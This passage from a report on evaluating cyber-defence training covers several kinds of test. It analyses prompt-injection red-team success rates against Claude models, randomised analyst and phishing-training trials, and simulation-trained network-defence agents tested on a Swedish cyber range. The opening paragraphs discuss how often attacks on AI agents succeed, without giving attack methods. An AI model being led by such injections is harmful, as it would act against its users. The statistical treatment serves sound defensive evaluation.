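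Measurements by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, fall between the two extremes. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against that model 4.7 per cent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after a hundred. The much lower rate after a hundred suggests that some targets were much harder to break than average. Gray Swan used a fixed pool of attacks, which it had selected because they worked on several models.

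Anthropic's results for the later Claude Opus 5 show even stronger clustering. An adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer with extended thinking switched on. The attacker succeeded in 0.54 per cent of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in one scenario. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have affected about nine scenarios. The success rate by scenario is therefore 7 per cent. Someone choosing a model needs both rates, and would also want to know which scenario was affected.

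Attacks that never succeed in testing may still succeed occasionally in practice. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, an attacker will fail 300 times in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Seeing no success in 300 independent trials therefore rules out only rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with no successes in n trials is 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

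The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a zero of this sort, as attackers broke none of 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of thumb, that result is compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3 per cent of scenarios. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, and counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the limit to 0.23 per cent, but only if attempts within a scenario were independent. The model was also protected by Anthropic's strongest safeguards in that test. Without them, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended thinking and 15 when it didn't.

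No formula covers attacks unlike those in the test. When Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use scenarios, Anthropic planned stronger ones. That was sensible, given that attackers later reached a 78.6 per cent success rate against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface.

### Making the comparison fair

Suppose a team takes 60 minutes to complete a test before training and 40 minutes to complete a similar one afterwards. A control group takes both tests without the training and improves from 60 minutes to 48, because its members are now familiar with the cyber range. The training then accounts for only 8 of the 20 minutes the team saved. Organisers should assign people to the groups at random, or the keenest analysts may all end up in the one that trains. Maennel describes testing before and after training, with a control group, as one way of measuring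 learning. But she found no widely accepted method of evaluating cyber exercises, and much of the evidence in the literature was anecdotal.

Programs need a different precaution, because they can memorise thousands of examples. Testers keep some attacks out of training and use them only for measurement. These held-out attacks must differ in kind from the training attacks. If one program writes 1,000 phishing emails and the testers hold back every tenth, the defender will be tested on near-copies of emails it has already seen. Axelsson raised this objection to a study he had used for some of his own assumptions. The developers had trained its detectors on data very similar to the test data, so the low false-alarm rates were less impressive than they looked.

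Outside testers help because developers want a good result and may stop attacking once their defence holds. The benchmark that Anthropic now reports comes from Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and several model developers, and contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition. An attacker had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5 per cent for the most robust model from another company. Anthropic published this comparison itself and warns that the figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because participants in the competition had developed their attacks against that model, among others.

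Testers should also state in advance which measure they will judge the training by and how large a gain would count. If they record six independent measures, and chance alone produces an apparent improvement in each 5 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one apparent improvement is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. A team that picks its measure afterwards could report such an improvement as a real gain. Teams in this field have many measures to choose from. Erbacher cites a review of 19 papers on intrusion detection, which together used nine different main measures.

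### Reported and measured transfer

The easiest way to assess transfer is to ask the trainees. Krarup, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Authentic roles matter*, a study at an intensive care unit in a Danish teaching hospital. Doctors and nurses practised on a patient simulator in their own workplace, then had a 45-minute debrief. Of the 16 people interviewed, 81 per cent said that training in their own workplace increases transfer compared with training elsewhere.

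That percentage measures an opinion about transfer. Krarup and colleagues did not time responses or count errors on the ward, and had no comparison group that trained elsewhere. The first author, a senior doctor in the department, led the training programme and conducted the interviews, which could have made critical answers awkward. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise caution in generalising from one unit.

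The staff may still be right, since training with the same equipment and colleagues as in real work should help a skill carry over. But people can easily mistake a realistic exercise for an effective one. Krarup and colleagues cite a review in which only 20 per cent of studies found that trainees retained more knowledge from highly realistic simulations.

Their study also reports changes the hospital made, which anyone can verify and which are therefore firmer evidence than a claim to have learned something. One simulation showed that a package in the emergency tracheostomy kit was hard to open, and the hospital changed the equipment. After a simulated severe allergic reaction, the department began assigning an anaesthetist to the operating room every day in case of emergency.

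Trainees can tell security teams which scenarios felt absurd and which instructions nobody understood. To measure transfer, an organisation could randomly assign half of its teams to an exercise, wait three months, and then stage the same unannounced intrusion against all of them. It would record each team's response times, the attacks it missed, and the machines it disconnected needlessly.

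## Do people get better at defending through simulated attacks?

Researchers have run randomised trials on two groups who face simulated attacks: students learning to be security analysts, and employees who receive fake phishing emails from their employers. The student trial was small and ended when the exercise did. The phishing trials followed thousands of employees for months in their normal jobs, and the employees improved much less than the theory of practice and feedback would suggest.

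### Trainee analysts and a recorded attack

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack. Its most junior members, Tier 1 analysts, sort through alerts, most of them false alarms, and pass suspicious ones to senior colleagues. The work is monotonous and people often leave within a year, so the centre is always training new analysts.

In *T1GER*, Glas, Kersten and colleagues (2026) worked with a commercial centre that already trained its recruits on a cyber range. The range uses the same software analysts use every day, loaded with two days of recorded real traffic that includes about 300,000 security events. Trainees investigate an alert about Log4j, a logging program with a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on servers running it. In 16 tasks, they work out what triggered the alert, look for related activity and decide whether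 the attack succeeded.

In the original exercise, trainees who got stuck could ask a senior analyst, and they didn't see which answers were right until the end. The centre's senior analysts had noticed that some trainees didn't ask even when they needed to. When several asked at once, they had to wait. In the redesigned exercise, T1GER, trainees see an explanation of the correct answer as soon as they respond. For example, one question is whether the alert still matters now that a fixed version of Log4j exists. Trainees then learn that it does, because some machines may not have the update. They can also give up one point for a hint, and a leaderboard ranks them under pseudonyms.

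The trial took place at a German and a Dutch university. All the students attended a 90-minute lecture. A week later, they drew lots for one of the two versions and had 90 minutes to complete it. The group with the original version had a senior analyst in the room, while the T1GER group had nobody to ask about the content. Glas and colleagues analysed 144 of the 157 students, excluding one who skipped the final questionnaire and 12 who failed its attention check.

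| | Original (67 students) | T1GER (77 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within 90 minutes | 69% | 86% |
| Average time of those who finished | 73.4 min | 64.9 min |
| Motivation (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Ease of following the exercise (1 to 5) | 3.01 | 3.49 |
| Quiz: the centre's procedure | 57% | 55% |
| Quiz: the monitoring software | 69% | 68% |
| Quiz: the Log4j alert | 58% | 57% |
| Quiz: other alerts | 54% | 44% |

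The differences in time, motivation and ease remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eight outcomes at once. The difference in how many students finished did not remain significant, and none of the quiz differences were significant.

The time saved may be larger than the 8.5 minutes in the table, because the averages leave out everyone who ran out of time, and that removes more slow students from the original group than from the T1GER group. However, students were timed working through a lesson with explanations at hand, so the saving doesn't show how quickly they would deal with an alert alone. Some of it may come from not having to wait for the senior analyst. Finishing faster also doesn't always mean learning more, as the master's students took about eight minutes longer than the bachelor's students, after adjustment for other differences, and knew more about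 the Log4j attack afterwards.

The quiz could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups, because the trial had fewer than the 198 students Glas and colleagues had calculated they needed to detect one reliably. The questions about other alerts come closest to measuring transfer, and on these the T1GER group scored ten percentage points lower. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from no difference to about 20 points worse. Each category had only three questions, so the gap may well be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show that the faster version prepares people equally well for a different attack.

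The study also can't show how much either version taught, because the students took no quiz before the exercise and no group took the quiz without doing the exercise. We know only that the students scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Glas and colleagues didn't test them on live alerts or check what they remembered months later. Only 13 of the 144 had any experience with a security centre or its monitoring software, so they resemble new recruits but not experienced analysts.

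The trial's practical value is in saving senior analysts' time. If trainees learn about as much without a senior analyst in the room, a centre with high turnover can train each new recruit on arrival. Because the redesign changed several things at once, we don't know whether immediate feedback was responsible for the results. The hints probably weren't the cause, since students used only about two of the 16 on average, and those who used more did slightly worse on two parts of the quiz.

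### Feedback and scores in large live exercises

Locked Shields, an exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia organises every year, has a live red team that can react to what trainees do, unlike a recorded attack. National blue teams defend a fictional country's computer systems and earn points for keeping services running and stopping attacks. They also have to report incidents, examine evidence and answer legal and media questions. Glas and colleagues note that such exercises are meant to strengthen coordination between the people who detect attacks and those who respond, while the red team tries to avoid detection.

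During an exercise like this, a team can see on the scoreboard that it is losing points, but often can't tell which mistake was responsible. Instructors need days or weeks to work out what each team did, and by then the participants are back at their jobs and have forgotten why they made many of their decisions. Jan Vykopal and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic developed a tool that uses the scoring data to draw a timeline for each team immediately after the exercise, showing when the team gained or lost points and for what. Participants in an international exercise used the timeline and rated it positively, but the study, published in 2018, didn't test whether they defended better the next time.

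Rising scores wouldn't prove that simulated attacks make people better at defending. Suppose a country's team finishes tenth one year and third the next. The team may have learned from the exercise, but the country may also have sent different people, the organisers may have chosen attacks that suited the team, or the team may have practised at home for months. Since a ranking depends on the other teams, the team could also have climbed without improving if stronger rivals stayed away.

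Comparisons between newcomers and people who return to a range are also misleading, because those who return were often already better. Suppose 100 analysts score 50 points on average at their first exercise. The 20 keenest, who averaged 60, come back and average 66. They improved by 10 per cent, perhaps partly because they knew the range, but a company selling the training could compare 66 with 50 and advertise a gain of 32 per cent. A fair test would invite a random half of the first group back and later test everyone on a new attack.

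### Phishing tests with a control group

Simulated phishing is much easier to study. An employer sends fake phishing emails to its staff, and software records who clicks the link. Those who do usually see a page explaining that the email was a test and listing the warning signs they missed. This method, called embedded training, closely follows the loop of attack, response and feedback, and an employer can repeat it every month with thousands of people.

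In early research, volunteers in laboratory studies got better at recognising phishing after training, and several companies saw fewer clicks on phishing messages over time. But most of those companies had no untrained group for comparison, and the volunteers had agreed to spend time on the training, about 15 minutes in one study.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month test of the method on 14,773 employees of a large company. Some of the employees who fell for a simulated email saw an optional training page with advice, a video and a quiz. They became more likely to fall for later emails than those who received no training, possibly because the page gave them false confidence in the company's defences. A short warning at the top of a suspicious email did help, and a more detailed warning was no more effective.

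The largest trial with a control group took place at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees through eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023, using ten different emails. The hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups. People in the control group who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error message. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or interactive questions, and either general or specific to the email they had just fallen for.

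The table gives the share of people who clicked on five of the ten emails, and the average for all ten.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Average of the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
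| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The difference between the two averages is 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjusting for the email, the month and people's earlier mistakes, Ho and colleagues estimate that the odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower in the training groups. With so many participants, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the benefit is small. If an attacker sent an average email from the study to 1,000 employees, training would reduce clicks from 138 to 120.

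The choice of email mattered far more. Trained staff clicked on the email about the vacation policy nearly 30 times as often as the one about an account problem. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of all employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who first clicked on the eighth email.

Even where training worked best, it left a large organisation exposed. If the email about a login problem goes to 100 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 97 per cent without training and 68 per cent with it. To stop the attack, the organisation needs protection that still works after a click. Ho and colleagues suggest password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct website, and physical security keys.

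The hospital's compulsory annual course had no measurable effect. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it nearly a year earlier. Knowledge of this kind fades within months, so if the course helped, the first group should have clicked less. Because everyone had to take the course, the comparison can't rule out a small lasting benefit to all of them.

### A year of compulsory training without a control group

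*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. It studied more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group during 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to work. The failure rate was 8.5 per cent in January, before the training began, and averaged 4.2 per cent in the last three months of the year. Tóth and colleagues attribute the decline to the training.

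However, the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how far the rate would have fallen without training. It used 31 different emails, which fooled between zero and 36 per cent of recipients. A request to update personal information fooled 10.8 per cent, while a notice of new Teams messages fooled 2.6 per cent. If a company sent the first in January and the second in December, its failure rate would fall by three quarters even if nobody learned anything. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8 per cent, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

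Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 per cent of those who failed once did not fail again, and they take this as evidence that immediate feedback works. But most people who fail once would not fail again even without feedback. Suppose that every employee receives ten emails and always has a 5.1 per cent chance of falling for each one, the average in the study. The probability of failing exactly once is 10 × 0.051 × 0.949^9, or about 32 per cent, and the probability of failing at least once is 1 − 0.949^10, or about 41 per cent. So 78 per cent of those who failed would do so only once, even if nobody learned anything. The reported figure is lower, probably because some people are more easily fooled than others.

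When new staff joined the workforce in the study, they made up less than 10 per cent of it but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. Lack of practice with simulated phishing may be one reason. But they also didn't know yet what a normal message from the personnel department looked like, and they would have learned that without any phishing tests.

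### Why some people keep clicking

People who have clicked on a simulated phishing email are more likely to click on another. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 19,341 employees at an American university who received up to 17 simulated emails between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked.

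Some of this gap must come from lasting differences between people. An administrator who opens attachments from strangers all day will click more often than a colleague who seldom gets outside mail. But the click and the training page may also have changed how people behaved. Hydari and colleagues combined two statistical methods to separate these changes from the lasting differences.

One method gives more weight to employees who did something unusual for them, such as clicking for the first time, and less to those who clicked yet again. After this weighting, employees who clicked have similar recorded histories to those who didn't. The other method estimates each employee's general tendency to click from information such as their response to the first email, their department and their job.

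Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by a training page raises the chance of clicking on the next email by 7.1 percentage points when they use both methods, and by 1.4 points when they use only the second. They think the true effect lies between these figures, but both estimates depend on how well the records capture differences between employees. If the lower figure is right, lasting differences between employees account for nearly nine tenths of the apparent effect of an earlier click.

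These figures don't mean the training page makes people click more. Hydari and colleagues compare people who clicked and saw a page with people who did neither. Ho and colleagues compare people who would see a page if they clicked with people who would see an error message. Suppose clicking without bad consequences raises the chance of another click by five percentage points, and the page lowers it by two. Hydari and colleagues would then find an increase of three points, while a trial that compared the page with an error message would find that the page helps.

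The results on similar emails are harder to reconcile with ordinary learning. Hydari and colleagues recorded which tactics each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity or a reference to the university's own affairs. They measured the similarity of two emails by dividing the number of tactics they shared by the number that appeared in either. If one email uses authority and urgency and the next uses urgency and curiosity, they share one of three tactics, so their similarity is 0.33. By the higher estimate, an earlier click raised the chance of another by about 4 percentage points when the two emails shared no tactics, and by about 11 when they used the same tactics.

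Employees seem to have kept the habit that caught them out the first time. If the page had taught them to recognise the trick they had just fallen for, it should have helped most against another email using the same trick, since such near transfer is usually the easiest kind to achieve. They reported slightly more of the later emails to the security team, but only when those emails differed from the one they had clicked on.

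Pages seemed to work better when they both explained how the email had played on the reader's emotions or mental shortcuts and urged the reader to report such emails. With these pages, the effect of an earlier click almost disappeared. The approach is promising enough to test in a trial, but the university didn't assign the pages at random. It used the emotional explanations only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and people who fell for those emails were less likely to click again anyway.

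### Could better phishing training work?

Supporters of phishing training can argue that these studies tested training that few people read. At the hospital, more than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training only 24 per cent of the time. Also, only people who clicked saw a page, so at any given time many members of the training groups hadn't been trained. If a third of a group had seen a page by the time a typical email arrived, and the pages did nothing for the rest, a benefit of 1.7 points for the whole group would mean about 5 points for those who had seen one.

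That would be a better result for the training page, but the hospital would still gain only the 1.7 points. Training everyone might therefore do more good than training people only after they make a mistake. But the evidence that people need to spend longer on the pages is weak. Hospital employees who had spent more time on training did no better afterwards. At the university, people who stayed on the page for at least 20 seconds were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten. People who read slowly may differ in other ways from people who close the page at once, so neither result proves that reading is useless.

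Tóth and colleagues' study doesn't show whether making the training compulsory helps, because every employee had to take the course. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up trial by Lain and others in which compulsory training and rewards brought no additional benefit. Embedded training reduced failures a little in that trial, but so did emails that only warned people of consequences if they failed again. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reminding people that phishing exists.

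The evidence for interactive training is better. Hospital employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking in later simulated attacks than those who were shown one but didn't finish it. Careful people may be more likely to finish, which would produce the same result even if the exercise taught them nothing. Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished the plain text pages did no better than those who didn't, although careful people should have been more likely to finish those too. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish than a page that only requires scrolling to a button, so finishing one may be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

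If the whole 19 per cent were a real effect and every employee finished the exercise, the click rate would fall from about 12 per cent to 10 for an average email, and from 31 per cent to 27 for the vacation email. This is probably worth having if the exercise takes only a few minutes, but it wouldn't change what a determined attacker can achieve.

The best argument for phishing exercises may be that they teach people to report suspicious emails. An attack can fail even if several employees click, as long as someone else reports the email in time for the security team to delete it from other inboxes. Lain and colleagues gave employees at a company a button for reporting suspicious emails. Over 15 months, staff reported thousands of emails from hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company hadn't seen before. They reported the simulated emails so quickly that the company could have detected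 a new campaign within minutes.

That is good evidence for the button, though not necessarily for the training. Ho and colleagues didn't measure reporting, but Hydari and colleagues found that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of reporting the next email by about 0.8 percentage points. In an organisation of 1,000 people, around 125 would click on an average email. On the next email, those 125 people would make about one additional report and between two and nine additional clicks.

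One more report is of little use when around 56 of the 1,000 employees would report an average email anyway. The security team mainly needs the first few reports to arrive quickly, and none of these studies tested whether training makes people report faster. An organisation could find out by training a random half of its offices and comparing how long each half takes to send its first report. It would also need to count the harmless emails people report by mistake, since each takes up an analyst's time.

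### What phishing tests say about professional defenders

The disappointing results for office staff may not apply to security analysts, who join exercises to learn. A nurse who opens a fake email is trying to get through her inbox between patients, and the training page interrupts her. Most hospital employees spent less than half a minute on a training page, whereas the students in Glas and colleagues' trial spent more than an hour investigating one attack.

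The two groups also receive different feedback. Embedded training tells people only about their mistakes, so an employee who deletes a fake email without knowing why learns nothing from being right. A good debrief covers sound decisions as well as bad ones. Office workers can also stay safe by being suspicious of everything, though they will miss a few messages, while analysts must distinguish attacks from false alarms to be useful.

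Like office staff, though, analysts have to notice a rare attack among many harmless messages, often while tired or thinking about something else. An analyst who performs well in an exercise, where she has 90 minutes to investigate one alert, may miss the same attack on a busy shift. The phishing studies at least observed people in their normal work, which the T1GER trial did not.

Quiz scores are a poor substitute for observing what people do. Ho and colleagues report that earlier studies repeatedly found that awareness courses raise scores on security quizzes, but the hospital's annual course made no visible difference to how often staff clicked phishing links. Scores on the knowledge questions in the T1GER trial could be misleading in the same way. Two analysts with the same score might handle a real alert very differently, and an exercise might improve their work without improving their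 score.

A security centre already has recordings of real attacks, which it could use to test its analysts without warning. Several weeks after training, it could insert one into each analyst's ordinary stream of alerts. Senior staff would have to know about the test so that nobody shuts down a customer's server in response to an old attack.

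## Do network-defence agents trained in simulation work on real machines?

A simulation runs much faster than a real network, so a network-defence agent can make two million practice decisions before it defends anything. So far, researchers have tried such agents mainly on emulated networks, with mixed results. In a Swedish test on 37 machines, one trained agent did better than a simple hand-written rule and another did worse, but five people did far better than both agents.

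### An intrusion as a decision problem

Developers usually describe the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has seven parts:

- States (S) are the possible conditions of the whole network, including which machines the attacker controls.
- Actions (A) are the things the agent can do, such as restoring a machine or waiting.
- Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that the network moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
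- Rewards (R) are the points the agent receives after each step.
- Observations (Ω) are what the agent can see, such as alerts.
- Observation probabilities, O(o | s, a), give the chance of seeing o, given the state and the action.
- The discount factor (γ), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent doesn't see the state. It sees an alert and has to judge whether an attacker caused it. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is

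G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give an example of typical rewards: −2 when a host (a machine on the network) is compromised, −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose an episode lasts four steps and begins with an alert about a workstation. If the alert is genuine, the attacker controls one machine in the first step and gains another in each later step, and every compromised machine costs 2 points per step. Restoring the workstation works instantly and ends the attack. By the second step, the agent can tell whether the attack is real. With no discounting (γ = 1), three policies earn these returns:

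| Policy | Genuine attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | −19.6 | +0.4 |
| Wait one step, then restore if the attack is real | −2.7 | +0.4 |
| Restore at once | −0.7 | −0.7 |

In a genuine attack, the agent that waits one step gets −1.9 for the first step, −1 for restoring the workstation and 0.1 for each of the last two steps. If the alert is genuine with probability p, waiting earns −2.7p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, which is better than the −0.7 for restoring immediately when p is below about 35 per cent. With a discount factor γ of 0, only the current step's reward counts, and the agent would wait at any p below 55 per cent.

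The agent learns this over many episodes rather than calculating it. The most common method in recent work, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can change the policy, so that one lucky episode doesn't overturn what the agent has learned. If every alert in the simulation is genuine, p is always 1, and the agent learns to restore machines immediately, which causes needless disruption when an alert is false.

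### Testing an agent on the network it trained on

Much of the early work used the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions in which agents defend a simulated network. They gave researchers a common task and score. But Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) point out in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* that the second challenge, CAGE-2, offers only about 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. High scores on it show that an agent can solve that simulation, but not necessarily that it can defend real machines.

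Researchers also often test an agent on the same scenario it trained on, which is called singleton testing. The agent can then score well by memorising the answer instead of using the alerts. Singleton testing can confirm that the training algorithm found a good policy for that scenario, but not that the policy works in others.

Many agents can't be tested on a different network because their inputs and outputs are fixed. They receive their observations as a fixed-length list, with a place for each machine, and choose from a fixed list of actions. If a company adds a laptop to its network, the observation list has no place for it, and the developers have to train the agent again.

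### Where simulations differ from real networks

Hicks and colleagues draw on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They argue that the main obstacle to automated defence is turning the defence of a particular network into a task from which an agent can learn something useful, rather than choosing a training algorithm. They divide the sim-to-real gap into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap.

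The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including their machines, users and attackers. An agent can learn to exploit quirks of the simulator and then behave unpredictably outside it. If the simulated attackers are clumsy or predictable, the agent learns a defence that works only against such attackers. If there are no simulated users, it may learn to block traffic that real employees need, because nothing in training discouraged it.

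The modelling gap lies between the network and the POMDP. An agent trained on a company's live network, with real staff and intruders, would have no virtualisation gap but would still have a modelling gap. A single workstation may hold a terabyte of data, so someone has to decide which few facts the agent will observe. Someone also has to reduce the commands an administrator could type to a short list of actions, and the company's priorities to one number.

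Timing is also part of the modelling gap. Programs on a real network run at the same time and report late or out of order, but the agent makes decisions in separate steps. The length of a step changes how heavily a given discount factor reduces the weight of later losses. With γ = 0.99 and 30-second steps, a loss one hour away keeps 0.99^120, or about 30 per cent, of its weight. With five-second steps it keeps 0.99^720, or less than 0.1 per cent, so the agent would give almost no weight to an attack that does its damage an hour later.

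An early measurement suggests that policies trained in simulation can fail even in a closely matched emulation. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the original 2021 report on CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, which recorded a success rate of only 66 per cent when policies trained in the simulator ran on its emulated counterpart.

### The Swedish range test

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and tested them on Crate, a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency has used for exercises since 2008. The emulated network belongs to a fictional organisation that tracks aircraft maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. The network has 37 virtual machines, mostly running Windows. As far as the researchers could find, earlier tests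 of this kind on emulated networks all used fewer than ten machines.

An automated red team called Lore attacks the network for two hours, roughly the time it needs to reach its goals if nobody interferes. In its guided configuration, Lore attacks only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server, while in its exploratory configuration it chooses targets more randomly and can use more techniques. In some episodes, simulated employees exchange emails, open files and log in to other machines, while a simulated administrator runs commands remotely.

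Every 30 seconds, the defender's software collects new alerts and translates them into steps of an attack, such as an attempt to guess a password. If anything has changed, the agent can power off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. It can't undo a shutdown or a block, so if it mistakenly shuts down a machine in the first minute, it keeps losing points for two hours.

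The agents trained on two million simulated steps. The simulator varied the attacker's strategy, its starting point and the network's layout between episodes. The agents receive a graph of the network instead of a fixed list of machines. The graph shows each machine's type, its connections and the alerts about it. A neural network passes information along the connections, so the same policy works when the graph grows or shrinks. Two laptops with different names look identical to the agent unless their connections or alerts differ.

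The score is a cost that accumulates at every step:

cost = Σ (C + I) over machines the attacker controls + Σ A over machines the defender has powered off

An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Isolating a machine by blocking its traffic carries half the penalty of powering it off. The payroll server is rated 2 for confidentiality and 5 for both integrity and availability, so the penalty per step is 7 points if the attacker controls it, 5 if it is off and 2.5 if it is isolated.

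With these ratings, powering off the payroll server is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise control it more than about 71 per cent of the time. Isolating it is worthwhile only above about 36 per cent, assuming that isolation keeps the attacker out. The ratings therefore penalise overcautious defenders heavily.

### Only one trained agent beat the rule

Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each of four automated defenders. One did nothing. Another followed a hand-written rule and intervened on any machine that showed signs of an attack. The other two were trained agents, one trained with perfect alerts and the other with noisy ones. With noise, the simulator falsely showed each possible attack step 1 per cent of the time and hid real ones 1 per cent of the time. Five people with experience of log analysis also defended the network, always with simulated employees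 present.

The table gives the average total cost, with lower numbers being better.

| Defender | Exploratory, no employees | Guided, no employees | Exploratory, employees | Guided, employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 11,020 | 2,904 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | 11,586 | 4,721 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained without noise | 12,422 | 6,307 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained with noise | 7,779 | 3,214 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
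| People | not tested | not tested | 2,875 | 2,956 |

According to the abstract, the reinforcement learning agents were "overall more efficient" than the hand-written rule. The table supports this only for the agent trained with noise, which beat the rule in all four conditions. The agent trained without noise lost to the rule in all four. The two agents' average cost was slightly lower than the rule's in three conditions, but anyone using these agents would deploy one or the other. The paper's introduction is more accurate, since only one agent is described there as consistently beating the rule.

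Against the guided attacker, doing nothing led to a lower penalty than any automated defence. That attacker took few valuable machines, so a defender had to be very precise to prevent more penalties than its interventions added. The three people who faced it also averaged a slightly higher penalty than doing nothing, and only one of them did better than doing nothing. Against the exploratory attacker, the people reduced the penalty by 74 per cent compared with doing nothing, while the agent trained with noise reduced it by 21 per cent.

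Even that 21 per cent is uncertain, because about 30 episodes per agent over four conditions leaves only seven or eight episodes behind each average. The noise-trained agent's results against the exploratory attacker varied widely, partly because it sometimes let Lore into the employees' computers. Its average cost of 8,597 has a standard deviation of 4,745, which implies a standard error of roughly 1,700. Its advantage of 2,278 points over doing nothing could therefore be due to chance. Against the guided attacker, its advantage over the rule is much less likely to be due to chance.

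Separating the two kinds of cost shows why the agents did so badly. These are the figures with simulated employees present:

| Defender | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: disruption | Guided: attack | Guided: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Trained without noise | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Trained with noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
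| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

All of these defenders limited the attacker's gains, but the automated ones disabled too many machines, especially when employees were setting off alerts. Against the guided attacker, adding employees raised the noise-trained agent's cost by about 80 per cent and roughly doubled the costs of the other trained agent and the rule. Adding employees made much less difference against the exploratory attacker, probably because that attacker already triggered alerts by scanning machines it couldn't capture.

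The ranking depends on how much the organisation values each kind of harm. With employees present, damage by the guided attacker would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the noise-trained agent did better than doing nothing. For the people to do better than doing nothing, it would have to count only about 10 per cent more. The cost function also stops counting after two hours and counts an intrusion only while it lasts. A company whose salary records were published online might reasonably decide that doing nothing was worse than its score of 2,883 points suggests.

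The people had the advantage of more information. They worked from the monitoring system's dashboard, while the agents received only the translated attack steps. The translation was designed to catch every attack, even if that meant more false alarms, so it turned most alerts into signs of an attack, whatever their origin. An analyst can ignore a suspicious login after seeing that it belongs to the administrator, but an agent learns only that "a login attempt occurred". Giving the agents better observations might narrow the gap between them and the people without any change to the training. The size of that gap is uncertain anyway, because only five people took part.

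### How noise and variety in training help

In the simulator without noise, an alert was proof of an attack, so the agent could safely respond at once. On the range, Nyberg and colleagues counted alerts in episodes without an attacker. For each attack step the agent watches for, the chance of a false alert was 1.7 per cent per time step without simulated employees and 3.3 per cent with them. The higher rate produces about eight false alerts for each attack step over a 240-step episode. Real attack steps are much rarer than opportunities for false alerts, so the earlier warning about base rates applies here too.

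Adding false alerts in training made the agent wait more often, 94 per cent of the time compared with 85 per cent without them. The rate of false alerts in training was still well below the rate on the range, so a rate closer to the measured one might have helped more. That would be easy to test in the simulator, although too many false alerts could teach an agent to ignore genuine ones.

Varying the network may also have helped, but the evidence is weaker. In each test episode, Nyberg and colleagues randomly removed some of three machines, which made no significant difference to any defender. None of the three lay on the guided attacker's route, and the rest of the network stayed the same. The simulator had also used models of the same network. The test therefore shows that the agent can cope with small changes to the network it trained for, but not that it could defend another company's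 network.

### What went wrong on the range

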